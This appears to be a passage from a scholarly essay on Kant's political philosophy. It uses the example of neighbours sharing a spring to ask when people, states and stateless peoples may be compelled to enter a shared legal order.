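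But Anna's strength adds nothing to her title. If Bernd hired thirty men the next day, his title would be no better than hers. A strong outsider who has no dispute in the valley, and whom nobody there can affect, has no title at all. Anna's announcement doesn't help her either, because she has to stay within the limits on a founder whatever she calls herself. If her cousin only enforces Anna's wishes, Anna is one private person using force against another, and Bernd may rightfully resist her. He still has to accept a genuine common judge if she offers one.

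But somebody has to decide whether Anna's court is genuine. Before a public authority exists, nobody can certify it, so Bernd and everyone else concerned must judge for themselves whether she is setting up a state at all. This seems to bring back the private judgment that a court was supposed to replace.

It does so only in part. Two ballplayers can't ask an umpire to rule on whether he is the umpire, but once they have recognised him, they can let him decide whether the runner was safe. Similarly, Bernd can judge for himself that there is a court and still obey a ruling he thinks mistaken. If he says that it is no court because it ruled against him, he is still relying on private judgment about the water.

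People can also check whether the court published its rules before the dispute arose, whether Anna can dismiss the judge, and whether she has ever lost a case and had to hand anything over. Most of this evidence appears only after the court has been sitting for a while. On the first day, an honest founder and a usurper may look much the same, so Bernd could resist an honest one in good faith. Anna can make this mistake less likely by putting her basin under the judge's control before she demands that Bernd do the same with his orchard.

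The objection does show that people can easily abuse the permission. Kant could hardly deny this, since he expects most founders to keep the power they have won.

### Starting an order and obeying one

Anna has permission to found a civil condition only while she and Bernd have no common authority. Once the court is working, she no longer needs §8, and the court is responsible for dealing with any defiance by Bernd. The court might still authorise her to act, for example by collecting a debt herself, but only as far as its ruling allowed. Ripstein points out that Roman private law, from which Kant drew his examples of enforceable obligations, had no central system for enforcing private claims.

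Bernd can't use §8 against the court either. If he dislikes its rulings, he may not set up a second court and force Anna into it, because they already have a common judge.

A wrongful founding does not release Bernd from obedience either. Kant discusses a similar case at 8:372–373, where an unlawful revolution brings about a more lawful constitution. He says that nobody may then return the people to the old constitution, even though the old state could rightly have punished the rebels. If Anna used far too much force, or had no right to compel Bernd because he was packing to leave, he would have a serious complaint against her, but it would not void the court's later rulings. If it did, anyone could escape a legal order by finding a crime in its early history, and on Kant's own account of how legal orders begin, there usually is such a crime.

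Kant takes a similar view of possessions in a note at 8:347–348. People who acquired things in the state of nature in ways that later law forbids may keep them after the transition as honest, though not lawful, possessions. Nobody may acquire anything in those ways again. Kant does not apply this to the founding of states, but the comparison explains how Anna's use of force could be permissible one day and a crime the next.

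## Which order may a person be forced to enter?

Suppose Anna observes all the limits on a founder. She proposes a judge from another valley who has no interest in the spring, and she puts her basin under his control before she asks anything of Bernd. Bernd replies that he is now willing to live under a common judge, but wants a different one who applies different rules. Because he no longer refuses law as such, only the law Anna proposes, she needs a further reason to force him into it.

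### "Some civil constitution"

In the note at 8:349, Kant requires all people who can influence one another to belong to "some civil constitution". The word "some" reflects the German of *Zum ewigen Frieden*, which has "irgend einer bürgerlichen Verfassung", and "irgend ein" means "some or other". So the postulate doesn't give Anna the right to choose the constitution for both of them.

Shortly before the phrase, Kant demands that the neighbour enter a "gemeinschaftlich-gesetzlich" condition, meaning one of shared law. Bernd must therefore join an order that also binds Anna, even though the phrase taken alone might allow them to belong to different constitutions. Kant does not say in the note which order they must share.

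In the article that follows the note, Kant requires the civil constitution of every state to be republican. Perhaps an order must be republican before anyone may force others into it. Or perhaps people may be forced into any order, and its rulers then have a duty to make it republican.

### Two orders and no order

A numerical example helps to distinguish leaving the state of nature from choosing which order to enter. In each pair of numbers, the first is how much water Anna can securely call her own, and the second is how much Bernd can.

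- **No order: (0, 0).** Both may have full jugs, but neither has a secure right to what is in them.
- **Order A: (3, 1).** Whoever has built works at the spring draws first, which favours Anna.
- **Order B: (1, 3).** Whoever has more land to water draws first, which favours Bernd.

The duty to leave the state of nature rules out (0, 0), but it gives no reason to prefer A to B, since each would provide a common lawgiver, judge and enforcer.

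Anna could not break the tie by showing that A produces more water in total, say (5, 1). Capps and Rivers explain why Kant refuses to found political order on happiness, by which he means any end that people want from government, such as security or welfare. People disagree about what makes them happy, so happiness cannot support a principle that holds for everyone. A government becomes despotic when it acts on its own view of its subjects' happiness instead of securing their equal freedom to pursue their own.

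The duty also holds no matter how well people live without an order. Suppose honest barter lets each neighbour draw two measures of water in the state of nature. Order B would then leave Anna with less than she has now, so Hobbes's appeal to her interests would give her no reason to enter it. On Kant's argument, she still may not insist on staying out, because she has her two measures only as long as Bernd chooses to leave them to her.

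If Bernd sincerely offers to enter B, he is not refusing a civil condition, so he does Anna no wrong that would justify forcing him into A. Likewise, he may not force her into B. But if each holds out for the order that favours them, they stay at (0, 0), even though both are ready for law.

So a person who is ready for law must also be ready to let something other than his own preference decide between the orders. The neighbours could toss a coin, which would give each an expected two measures. They could also alternate between A and B each year, or ask a stranger to choose. If Bernd rejects every method that might lead to A, he still accepts no judgment except his own. They may also disagree about the method. Anna might propose a vote of all the households because most of them are her relatives. Kant gives no procedure for settling this disagreement, but Koltonski's test narrows it, since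 nobody could responsibly call a method neutral if it can produce only one result.

### When one order already works

Now suppose A already exists. Twenty households have taken their disputes to its court for years, and its officers carry out the rulings. Bernd can sue there on the same terms as anyone else and has the same say in changing the rules. He still thinks B is fairer, and he may be right.

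His position is nevertheless much weaker than before. When there was no order, Anna would have been choosing for him if she had imposed A. Now he wants twenty households to set aside a working court until they accept his rules, and in the meantime he would go on judging his own case. He has to obey A because it settles disputes for everyone in the valley, whether or not its terms are better than B's. If B had been the working order, Anna would have had to obey it for the same reason and accept one measure of water.

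Waldron's reply to Simmons relies on a similar idea, that people may owe support to an institution partly because it is effective and has no rival. But an effective institution isn't necessarily a common authority. If the twenty households had founded A only to arbitrate among themselves and would not let Bernd sue, A would be a private association, and on Ripstein's account its members could not bind him.

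On this argument, moving first helps only if others end up using the order that results. If Anna hurries to open a court before Bernd has finished drafting B, she gains nothing at first, because a court that only she uses does not settle anyone else's disputes. But if she is strong enough to keep it open for ten years, and the other households come to rely on it, it will have become the valley's court. A Kantian has to accept this, just as he has to accept that an order founded by force can later become binding. Bernd may go on arguing for B, but he has to make his case to A's legislature.

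### Law, force and freedom

Anna's twenty armed men could settle every dispute in the valley by frightening people, but that would not create a civil condition. In his *Anthropology* of 1798 (7:330–331), Kant distinguishes four conditions by whether they contain law, force and freedom. Varden's *Leaving the State of Nature* sets them out as follows.

| Condition | Law | Force | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
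| Anarchy | yes | no | yes |
| Despotism | yes | yes | no |
| Barbarism | no | yes | no |
| Republic | yes | yes | yes |

The valley would be an anarchy if the neighbours agreed on a good set of rules but had nobody to enforce them. It would be barbarous if the armed men took water whenever they liked. It would be a despotism if they enforced fixed rules that Anna had written to suit herself. Kant adds that only a republic deserves to be called a true civil constitution, and that he does not mean a democracy by "republic".

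Translators disagree about how to render the German "Gewalt", given here as "force". Varden prefers "violence". Jan Joerden, whom she cites, takes Kant to mean the authority of a state. On his reading, a barbarous regime is an unjust state, whereas on many other readings barbarism is a violent form of the state of nature. Someone living under such a regime would need to know whether it is a state, because Kant forbids people to overthrow a state but holds that they have a duty to leave a state of nature.

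### Three powers

In 1795, Kant defined a republic as a state that separates the executive from the legislature. This definition does not depend on whether one person, a few or all hold supreme power, so a monarchy can be governed in a republican manner. He mentioned Frederick II of Prussia, who at least said that he was only the highest servant of the state.

Kant even thinks that a democracy in the strict sense, in which everybody both makes and executes the laws, has to be despotic. Its decisions are supposed to be made by "all", but they may concern one person and go against him, and then not everyone has really decided. Suppose the twenty households met every week and voted on how much water Bernd could have. He would have a vote, but his share would depend on what his neighbours decided that week rather than on a law.

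By 1797 Kant has added an independent judiciary. Capps and Rivers describe the three powers as both coordinate and subordinate: each is supreme in its own work and depends on the others for the rest. The legislature may dismiss the ruler but may not punish him. The ruler appoints judges but may not decide cases, and judges apply laws they did not make. Kant also wants the verdict to come from fellow citizens chosen for the particular case, which Capps and Rivers take to mean a jury.

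Anna and Bernd cannot fill these offices by themselves. If she makes the laws and he enforces them, one of them still has to judge their quarrel. Two people can therefore have a dispute but cannot form a republic without bringing in others or joining a larger community.

Kant rejects the claim that the best-run government is the best government, because examples of good rule prove nothing about a constitution. Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome as well as anybody, but one left Domitian as his successor and the other left Commodus. A good constitution would have prevented this, because people knew early enough that Domitian and Commodus were unfit. The same reply applies if Anna objects that her cousin is wise and fair, and could do all three jobs better than three strangers. Even if the cousin never makes a mistake, Bernd may fairly ask who will hold the office after him and who could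 keep a bad candidate out.

### What a whole people could agree to

Separate offices can still produce unjust laws, so Kant relies on the original contract to judge the laws themselves. Earlier theorists had trouble with this idea, and Capps and Rivers find that Kant did too in his early notes on Hobbes. If the contract comes first and creates the supreme power, it is hard to see what makes the contract binding, but if the supreme power comes first, the contract doesn't limit it. Kant escapes this dilemma because his contract is only a test for laws, so it doesn't have to come before or after the supreme power.

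In the essay on theory and practice (8:297), Kant says that a law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. If they could agree, subjects must regard the law as just, even if they would refuse it if asked today. His example is a war tax. Subjects who think the war is unnecessary cannot call the tax unjust on that ground, because the war might be necessary and they are not entitled to decide whether it is. But if the state taxes some landowners and spares others in the same position, subjects can see that a whole people could not agree to the tax.

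Both orders in the example pass the test. Bernd would not agree to A, but a people could agree to reward those who build, and could also agree to B's preference for those with more land. Besides privileges of birth, the test excludes an order that nobody can ever change. In his essay on enlightenment (8:39), Kant argues that an assembly of clergy could not bind a people to a fixed creed forever, because no people could impose on itself a law that prevents later generations from correcting their errors. If Anna wrote A so that no legislature could ever replace it with B, Bernd could refuse it for this reason, whatever share of the water it gave him.

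Varden argues that the right to freedom also requires the state to guarantee unconditional relief for the poor. Once a state has a monopoly on force, the poor may not take what they need, so their survival can depend on whether someone chooses to employ them or give them charity. An order could give Anna the whole spring (4, 0) and let her sell or give water to Bernd as she pleases. On Varden's argument, this order would be objectionable because Bernd would live by Anna's permission, even if she gave him more water than he gets under B.

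An order can meet the standard of what a people could agree to without giving everyone a vote. Kant excludes women, servants and hired labourers from voting. He calls them passive citizens, because he thinks they depend on other people for their living. So if Bernd took paid work on Anna's land, Kant would let A bind him without giving him a part in making its laws. Capps and Rivers call these examples unpalatable but defend the distinction, since some people, such as young children, cannot take an active part in government. Their defence covers children, but it does not explain why a grown man should lose his say over the spring because he works for the person he is in dispute with.

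### What provisional rights already fix

The example treats orders A and B as equally open before either exists. That may be wrong if the neighbours already have provisional rights. Anna has her basin and Bernd his orchard, so someone could argue that an order is acceptable only if it confirms these holdings as they are.

Kant gives this view some support. In §44 he says the laws about mine and thine in the state of nature contain the same thing as those in the civil condition. He also says that if nothing could be even provisionally mine in the state of nature, people would have no duties about external things and so would not be commanded to leave that state (6:312–313). These remarks fit Byrd and Hruschka's reading. If Anna's taking of the basin already binds others, the court's task is to protect a right she has, and an order that ignored it would wrong her.

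Kant calls possession before there is a state provisional, and says that people hold it "in anticipation of and preparation for the civil condition" (6:257). He would hardly describe it this way if entering that condition simply cancelled it. This counts against the other extreme view, that provisional rights fix nothing before there is a state, so the first legislature could divide the valley as if nobody had ever lived there.

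Varden takes a position between the two. She imagines two people who arrive at a mountain lake at the same moment, both wanting to fish from the same spot. They can work out by reason that neither may subject the other to his arbitrary choice, but not which of them gets the spot. Arriving first would count for something, but it would not be enough to give either of them enforceable fishing rights. Locke's rule that people may take land as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others is also indeterminate, because it does not fix how much is enough. Kant says that the indeterminate quantity and quality of what people can acquire makes original acquisition the hardest problem to solve (6:266).

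This middle position fits the texts best. It explains why the same kinds of rights exist before and after the state is founded, although only public law fixes their limits. It also fits Kant's view that a state may tax its citizens to support the poor, which would be hard to justify if conclusive rights were simply people's earlier holdings with state enforcement added.

In the valley, a founding legislature should therefore begin from what people hold, and it needs a public reason to change it. It may limit how much Anna's basin takes in a dry month, but it may not give her Bernd's orchard to penalize him for arriving late. The holdings do not decide between A and B, however. Anna's basin is a reason to count her building work, and Bernd's orchard is a reason to count his need for water, but neither fixed the shares before there was a law.

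### How defective may an order be?

Few actual governments pass all these tests. If only a true republic counts, most people in history have lived in a state of nature and owed their governments nothing. But if a government only has to be able to make people obey it, the armed men might qualify.

Waldron is close to the permissive end, since he thinks people need a single public settlement and must accept it even when they think it is mistaken. Capps and Rivers classify him as a normative positivist and object that such readings leave room for governments that violate innate right. They think these readings would turn Kant's postulate of public right into a postulate of "positive right", on which whatever can coerce us is rightful. Waldron could reply that his argument concerns good-faith disagreement about justice, so it doesn't support rulers who don't care about justice. But that reply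 already requires a government to be more than effective.

Capps and Rivers hold that a civil condition has a definite form, with three separate powers and a basis in innate right. They do not conclude that Bernd could refuse any order that lacked this form. If laws bound people only when their content passed a moral test, every citizen and official would have to judge each law for himself, and that would restore private judgment. They take the ideal republic to be a norm for interpreting and improving real institutions, which express it imperfectly. They accept that citizens have a duty to remain in an imperfect order, and they quote Kant's remark that even an absolute monarch can govern in a republican manner. They therefore set a much stricter standard for what public law is than for when people must obey it.

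Ripstein's requirement of three public branches rules out rule by a strongman. Varden believes Ripstein equates Kant's republic with the minimally just state, the least that can place people under political obligations. She has done the same in most of her own work, though she requires more of such a state than he does. She thinks despotism creates at most prudential obligations, so a person may have good reason to obey a despot but does not owe him obedience.

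Both of them hold that the Nazi regime created no political obligations because it was barbarous. Varden now sees a difficulty. If Germany was simply in a state of nature in those years, where no punishment is rightful, it is unclear what authority courts later had to punish people for their part in the regime. She concludes that the choice between state of nature and civil condition is too crude for real societies. Kant's four conditions are ideas that no society matches exactly, and a mostly republican state can contain pockets of barbarism or despotism.

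The valley could have such a pocket if A's court settled every dispute about water fairly but never heard a servant's complaint against the household that beat her. It would be odd to say either that the twenty households have no law or that the servant has a common judge. Varden's approach describes this case better than a single yes or no, but it makes compulsion harder to justify in practice, because someone has to decide how much of an order may fail in this way before people can refuse to enter it.

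Kant's German shows that the order must at least be a legal one. In a note to the first appendix (8:373), he says that "irgend eine" constitution is better than none, using the same indefinite phrase as in the postulate. He describes this constitution as "rechtlich", meaning that it has the form of law, though perhaps only to a small degree "rechtmäßig", meaning that it accords with right. A legal order may therefore be quite unjust and still be better than anarchy, but armed men who take what they like do not provide a legal order.

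In the note, Kant says people should let a defective order stand for a time because a hasty reform might leave them with no order at all. This reason has less weight when Anna is only about to found an order, or when the valley is about to bring in a holdout. Suppose her cousin both makes and enforces the rules, and Bernd says he will join as soon as somebody else takes over one of these jobs. The valley could quickly meet his demand. Forcing him into the despotic version would then be hard to defend, since he is offering to enter a better civil condition with the same people. If the only alternative to the cousin's rule were fighting, Bernd's case would be weaker, and Kant's note would support the permissive reading.

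### Revolution and reform

Once Bernd is under A, he may not overthrow it. Kant allows no exception, even for a legislature whose abuse of power seems unbearable (6:320). He argues that the people could have a right to resist only if a public law gave them one. The highest legislation would then contain a rule that it is not the highest, which is a contradiction. Kant also asks who would judge a dispute between the people and their sovereign. If the people decided that he had lost his authority, they would be judging their own case, as Anna and Bernd did before they had a court.

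This is a good argument against a legal right to revolution, but it does not show that every violent regime is a legal order. If A's officers turned into a gang that robbed people without any rule, resisting them would not overthrow a civil condition, because none would be left. Varden credits Hannah Arendt and Katrin Flikschuh with the related complaint that it is unsatisfying to treat violent resistance to a government as revolution. However, people who rebel usually claim that their government has already become a gang. A Kantian can ask them for evidence that anyone could check, such as that the courts have stopped hearing cases, but cannot provide a judge to examine it.

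Capps and Rivers point to Kant's statement that subjects, though they may not resist, may complain if the ruler breaks the law, for example by distributing taxes or military service unequally (6:319). Subjects may also criticise the government in print. Capps and Rivers think that Kant's theory also allows a court to declare that the executive, or even the legislature, has violated someone's right, though they admit that Kant never says so directly. The court could not enforce this declaration, since no one has the power to coerce the highest executive. They also identify a few commands that a person may refuse to carry out, such as an order to give false testimony or to practise a religion. Refusing coerces nobody, and no legislature could have consented to such commands on his behalf.

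The duty to improve the order falls mainly on those who govern. Kant says in §52 (6:340) that the old forms of the state are only the letter of the original contract and may remain as long as people are used to them. The spirit of the contract obliges the authorities to change how they govern, gradually and continually, until their government has the effect of a pure republic. A's legislature could keep its name and its old meeting hall, but it should take enforcement out of the cousin's hands and consider whether its rule about building is fair to farmers.

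"Gradually" can easily become an excuse. In the note at 8:373, Kant lets rulers leave an unjust public law in place only until everything is ripe for change or peaceful means have brought it close to ripeness. At 8:347, he lets states delay restoring the freedom they have taken from others, but not to a date that will never come. The same limit should apply to unjust public laws. If A's legislature has promised Bernd a review every spring for fifteen years and has never held one, it no longer counts as reforming gradually. Bernd still may not rebel. This is the most uncomfortable part of Kant's view, because the people with the duty to reform are often those who gain most from not doing it.

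If a revolution nevertheless succeeds, subjects must obey the new government as good citizens (6:323), just as they must obey an order that was wrongfully founded. Suppose Bernd and his friends drive out A's officers and set up B. Once B's courts hear everybody's disputes, Anna has to accept her one measure of water for the same reason Bernd once had to accept his. If she used force to restore A, she would start a second revolution.

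There must be an interval in which neither the old order nor the new one works, and Kant does not say how people can tell when it has ended. Afterwards, he holds, a deposed monarch who returns to private life may not be punished for what he did as ruler. If the monarch instead tries to regain his throne, Kant says that he keeps his right to it, because the uprising that removed him was unjust. This is hard to reconcile with his former subjects' duty to the new government, and with Kant's statement two years earlier that nobody may lead a people back to its old constitution. Kant leaves it to the right of nations to settle whether other states may join forces to restore him.

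## May states and peoples be compelled?

Anna and Bernd now live under a common court. Clara lives in the next valley, which has its own legislature, officers and judges. Both valleys take water from a river along their border, and nobody has the authority to decide how much each may take. Anna's valley proposes a common court for the river, with the power to enforce its rulings, but Clara's valley refuses because it wants to go on judging for itself. Kant does not let Anna's valley force Clara's to join, even though Bernd once gave the same reason for refusing and the valleys can no more avoid each other than he and Anna could.

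### What Kant says about states

In the second definitive article of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant at first seems to allow such compulsion. He writes that peoples organised as states are like individuals in the state of nature. They harm one another just by being neighbours, and each can and ought to demand that the others enter with it into a constitution similar to a civil one (8:354). This is close to what he says about a lawless neighbour in the note at 8:349, but there he uses *nötigen*, to compel, and here he uses the weaker verb *fordern*. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, would translate *fordern* as "ask", because Kant so often calls the federation of states voluntary. "Demand" is the more usual translation, and it does not imply a right to compel, since Anna's valley may demand something that it may not take by force.

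Kant explicitly exempts states from the rule that individuals in a lawless condition ought to leave it (8:355–356). He argues that states already have a legal constitution within their borders. They have therefore "outgrown" coercion by others who would bring them under a wider constitution according to those others' conception of right.

Kant nevertheless holds that reason condemns war as a way of pursuing rights and makes peace an immediate duty. States therefore need a league that protects every member's freedom without subjecting any of them to public laws and coercion. Kant hopes that a powerful and enlightened people will form a republic and that other states will join it in such a league (8:356).

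Kant then seems to take the exception back. He says that, according to reason, states can leave their lawless condition only as individuals do, by giving up their wild freedom and forming a state of peoples that would eventually include everyone on earth. But states do not want this, given their conception of international right. They will have to make do with a "negative surrogate" for the "positive idea of a world republic", a growing league that prevents war but is always at risk of failing (8:357). Kant has also just called a state of peoples contradictory, because many peoples under one legislature would be a single people (8:354).

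The *Doctrine of Right* keeps the union of states voluntary. The union has no sovereign power over its members, and since any of them may renounce it, they must renew it from time to time (6:344). Kant later describes a permanent congress that neighbouring states are free to join and may dissolve whenever they like (6:350–351). He contrasts it with the union of the American states, which rests on a constitution, so its members lack this freedom.

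Kant accepts that the two valleys are in a state of nature with each other, that they ought to leave it, and that Anna's valley may demand this of Clara's. The same was true of Bernd. But Kant denies that Anna's valley may enforce its demand, which is odd because he holds that a right and a title to compel are the same thing. Either a state has no full right to its neighbour's membership in a common order, or compelling a state does a wrong that compelling Bernd did not.

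### Another state's constitution

The fifth preliminary article forbids any state to interfere by force in the constitution and government of another (8:346). Kant considers whether such interference could be justified because a badly governed state sets other people a bad example. He replies that its troubles can serve them as a warning, and that a free person who sets a bad example does not injure anyone. He counts this article among the strict prohibitions, which states must obey at once, but he lets them abolish their standing armies gradually (8:347).

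The article has one exception. If a state has split in two and each part claims the whole, an outside state may help one of them, because there is no longer a constitution to interfere with. But while the conflict is still undecided, outsiders who intervene violate the rights of a people dealing with its own internal troubles. A state therefore needs some legal order to be protected, but even a poor one is enough. Kant even says that nobody can require a state to give up a despotic constitution as long as its neighbours might absorb it in the meantime (8:373).

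This ban doesn't quite settle the river question, since Clara's valley could keep its constitution and still answer to a court on one subject. The ban applies more directly to a general order with power over everything its members do. Thomason argues in *A Kantian Argument for Sovereignty Rights of Indigenous Peoples* that a state forced into such an order would have to give up its sovereignty, which would amount to dissolving the state.

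### A voluntary road to a world republic

In *Kant's Theory of Peace*, Kleingeld (2006) explains why compelling a state would wrong it. She says most commentators think Kant wanted only a league, while a few think he wanted a federation with coercive powers all along. She argues that he wanted both, with the federation as the goal and the voluntary league as the only way to reach it.

Kleingeld's reading resolves an apparent inconsistency at 8:357, where Kant seems to lower what reason requires because states dislike it, although he attacks other theorists for doing the same. She points out that Kant never says states will always refuse. On her reading, they refuse because they mistake international right for a right to stay in the state of nature, and they may come to see their mistake.

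Kleingeld argues that a strong republic shouldn't force other states into a federation to bring it about sooner, because this would override their citizens as joint lawmakers. Those citizens already make law together, at least ideally. Individuals in the state of nature have no law, so even a poor state is an improvement for them. Bernd lived alone on his hillside and belonged to no lawmaking people, so Anna could compel him without overriding a people's decision. In a draft for *Toward Perpetual Peace* that Kleingeld cites (23:168), Kant says states may resist such force because they have public right within them, whereas individuals in the state of nature do not.

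This seems to protect only republics, since the subjects of a despot do not make their own laws. Kleingeld replies with an analogy. Suppose the state dissolves a woman's marriage to a violent husband, as she wished, and then marries her to a man it believes to be just. He may indeed be just, but she had no say in the marriage. Likewise, people who want to be rid of their despot have not thereby agreed to join a particular federation.

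She also presses advocates of an immediate world state on how they would establish it. Most would let states join and leave as they please, which nobody would allow individuals in a state to do. A more consistent proposal she quotes would have the great powers, or all the nuclear powers, agree on a world state and then compel the rest to join. Kleingeld calls this structure despotic. It resembles Anna's plan to hire twenty armed men and announce a civil condition.

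In 1784 Kant still compared states to individuals without reservation, and he wanted a federation with a "united power" that would give even the smallest state its security (8:24). Kleingeld suggests that the French armies may have changed his mind. France was a republic, which he approved of, and it was absorbing its neighbours by force, but many of the people it freed from their rulers resisted.

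Her account explains what force would damage, at least where citizens make their own laws. It is less convincing about despotisms. There she relies on the people's capacity to govern themselves, but Bernd had that capacity too, and he would also have wanted to help choose which order he joined. A Kantian has to add that even a despotism with settled laws and courts is a legal order, so compelling it puts that order at risk, while Anna had no such order that could be destroyed. This seems to be what Kant means when he says that states have outgrown coercion. The exemption therefore protects people who have a legal order, whether or not they approve of it.

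### Are states enough like persons?

Nothing in this gives the valleys a way to settle their dispute. Clara's valley has excellent courts, but none with authority over Anna.

Ripstein argues in *Force and Freedom* that states need fewer common institutions than persons do. On his reading, a state's territory is more like a person's body than like Anna's basin, because it is the space in which the state acts, and the state has no private purposes for which it might want to acquire more. States can still disagree about where a border runs, so they need a court to hear such disputes, but not a common legislature or ruler. Like a person in bodily danger, a threatened state may defend itself but may not compel its neighbour to join any common institution.

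This fits Kant's preference for a congress. It works well for a quarrel over the boundary but rather badly for the river, which flows past both territories and belongs to neither. States also claim fish in the open sea, money under treaties, and debts owed by other governments. These look much more like Anna's basin than like her body. A voluntary court would help but would not provide assurance in Ripstein's sense, and it isn't obvious why states should need assurance less than persons do.

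Capps and Rivers also oppose reading a world state into Kant. They think he describes a loose confederation without coercive power, and they argue that law requires different institutions depending on whom it governs. On their view, republics, unlike individuals in the state of nature, already have all three branches of government, so they can live under law with one another without a further authority above them. Kant's texts favour this view more than any other. Two years after the essay, in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he still gave the league no coercive powers and wrote that members could renounce it. Neither Ripstein nor Capps and Rivers would let Anna's valley force Clara's to join.

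Byrd and Hruschka believe that Kant did move towards a state of states in 1797. Their best evidence is at 6:350, where he says that everything states have acquired remains provisional until there is a universal union of states, and compares this union with the one that turns a people into a state. Anna's right to her basin was provisional in this sense, and Kant allowed her to compel Bernd so that it could become conclusive. If the comparison holds fully, a state should have the same right to compel a neighbouring state. Of the readings said to have textual support, theirs comes closest to permitting such compulsion.

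But in the same section Kant doubts that such a union could work. It would cover so much of the earth that it could no longer govern or protect its members, and several smaller unions would be at war with one another. He concludes that perpetual peace is an idea that states can approach but not reach, and he recommends the congress as a way to approach it. It would be strange if he meant to let states force one another into an institution he thought would fail.

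Hodgson's chapter in *Kant's Political Theory*, edited by Ellis, presents what its subtitle calls the Kantian argument for a world state. It relies more on Kant's argument for having a state than on what he says about states. Hodgson's account of enforcement suggests how the argument goes. The valley's court can secure a strip of land for Anna against Bernd. But if Clara claims the same strip under her own valley's law, each woman can call on armed officers who have no authority over the other. The argument for Anna and Bernd leaving the state of nature would then apply to the two valleys as well.

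This is a serious difficulty, and a state's good internal constitution does not remove it. Still, it doesn't follow that Anna's valley may start the world state by force. Hodgson himself requires anyone who compels another to have the authority to do so. Anna's title under §8 came from a dispute between two people with no law at all, whereas law already governs nearly everything Clara does. One could therefore accept Hodgson's conclusion about what justice finally requires and Kleingeld's about how to get there. A reader who goes further and would allow states to be conquered to form a world republic is using Kant's premises to argue against what he wrote.

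### The unjust enemy

Kant comes closest to allowing such compulsion in §60 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:349). He defines an unjust enemy there as one whose publicly expressed will, in word or deed, reveals a maxim that would make peace among nations impossible if it were a universal rule. His example is a state that violates public treaties. Such a state threatens the freedom of all the others, so they may unite to take away its power to act in this way. They may not divide up the country, because its people cannot lose their original right to form a commonwealth. But in the usual modern translation, they may make the people adopt a new constitution less favourable to war.

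Two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant had said that neither side in a war can declare the other an unjust enemy, since no court exists to decide it (8:346–347). He had also forbidden forcible interference in another state's constitution. This ban is the easier of the two to reconcile with his later account of the unjust enemy, because it concerned a state that only sets a bad example, whereas the unjust enemy endangers everyone else. As for the lack of a court, Kant may have thought that a state which openly breaks its treaties makes a verdict unnecessary. He isn't entirely comfortable with the term, however, and adds that "unjust enemy" is a pleonasm in a state of nature, because that condition is itself one of injustice.

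Shell thinks readers often underestimate how much force Kant permits, including pre-emptive war. She also stresses that he allows no state to punish another. Augustine and Aquinas thought a war was just only if it aimed at punishment, and even Grotius thought punitive wars legitimate. Kant's coalition is defending itself and may use as much force as that requires, as long as it preserves the trust that a later peace will need. A new constitution is therefore justifiable only as a way to make the country safe for its neighbours.

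It is also unclear whether the coalition imposes the constitution. Kant's German, *annehmen zu lassen*, can mean to make the people adopt it or to let them. The old English translation goes further than "let" and treats adopting it as part of the people's own right. "Make" suits the sentence better, since Kant is listing what the victors may do instead of partitioning the country. Even on that reading, the people keep a state of their own, and nothing in §60 allows the victors to absorb it or enrol it in a league.

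Suppose Clara's valley signs a treaty about the river, breaks it every summer and announces that it will honour no treaty with anyone. Anna's valley and its allies may then seize the sluices, and perhaps insist that Clara's valley replace the council that ordered this with one that answers to the inhabitants. They may do neither if Clara's valley has merely declined to join a common court.

Kant can't have meant that a state becomes everyone's enemy just by staying outside a league, since he lets members renounce the league. But the definition could easily be read that way. If every state refused to join any league, states would remain in a state of nature forever, so a refusal also seems to express a maxim that would make peace impossible. To count as an enemy, a state must do more than refuse, such as break treaties or openly prepare for conquest, and other states should be able to see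 this without relying on one another's suspicions.

### Peoples without a state

If Clara's valley is protected because it has a legal constitution, a people without one should have no protection. Suppose the land beyond the hill belongs to herders who move with the seasons and have no legislature or written law. The note at 8:349 expressly includes "a people" in a mere state of nature among the neighbours one may require to join a shared legal order or leave.

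Kant nevertheless rejects this use of his claim. In §15 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:266), he asks whether Europeans might found colonies, by force if need be, to establish a civil union with such peoples and bring them into a rightful condition. He answers that this reasoning would sanction any means to a good end. Settlers need a contract to live on land that herders or hunters depend on, and the contract must not take advantage of the inhabitants' ignorance (6:353).

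Kant anticipates the objection that, with such scruples about using force at the beginning, the whole earth would still be lawless. He compares this to the excuse of revolutionaries who want to be unjust once so that they can establish justice more securely afterwards. Yet on his account Anna could compel Bernd, and he had expected legal orders to begin with force.

The answer depends partly on how the parties came to meet. In the case Kant describes at 6:266, we come into the neighbourhood of such a people by our own will, not by nature or chance. The colonists can avoid the herders by staying at home, unlike Anna and Bernd, who were both born in the valley. If somebody has to join or leave, the newcomers are the ones who can leave without giving up anything that is theirs. Kant thinks that, after some experience of European visitors, China wisely let them come but not enter, and Japan wisely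 admitted only the Dutch (8:359).

This is a good reply to colonists who have not yet set out, but it doesn't explain what condition the herders themselves are in. Milioni, in *Nomads, Territory, and the Kantian State*, considers this the neglected half of the puzzle. Most scholars have assumed that Kant places nomads in the state of nature, but the evidence is mixed. He calls them savages, and he objects to the colonists' means without disputing that these peoples lack a rightful condition. But he also mentions a nomadic people under a head of state (6:324), and his standard for what counts as a state is low enough to include some very unjust governments. As Milioni says, Kant had no reason to suppose that nomads lacked ways of making decisions, settling quarrels and enforcing the result.

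Stilz leaves open whether such peoples have a duty to form a state. Even if they have one, she argues, Europeans are in no position to enforce it, because there is no international institution to determine which communities are in a civil condition. A colonist who makes this judgment alone acts on a unilateral will. Milioni objects that this concedes too much, since it implies that the herders ought to give up their own institutions for something more European.

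Anna also had to judge for herself that Bernd had no law, and Kant let her act on that judgment. Koltonski's test helps explain why the colonists' case is different. Nobody could responsibly claim that one man on a hillside was already a civil condition. But sensible people disagree about whether a people with elders, councils and settled customs has one, and the colonists are poorly placed to decide because they want the land.

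Ripstein avoids the question of status by holding that settlers must treat the people they meet as if they were already in a civil condition, whether or not they are. This gives the settlers a clear rule, but Milioni replies that other people need to know more. If states form a league, for example, somebody has to decide whether the herders may join it and whether Kant's rules for relations between states apply to them.

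Flikschuh goes much further and limits the duty itself. In an early essay, Kant had tied the need for civil institutions to settled societies with stable property, since nomads who disagree can go their separate ways. Flikschuh thinks he still held this view when he turned against colonialism. She concludes that the duty to leave the state of nature arises within a European way of life and may not hold outside it. On her view, Europeans who find nothing they recognise as a state elsewhere should question their own framework before imposing it on anyone.

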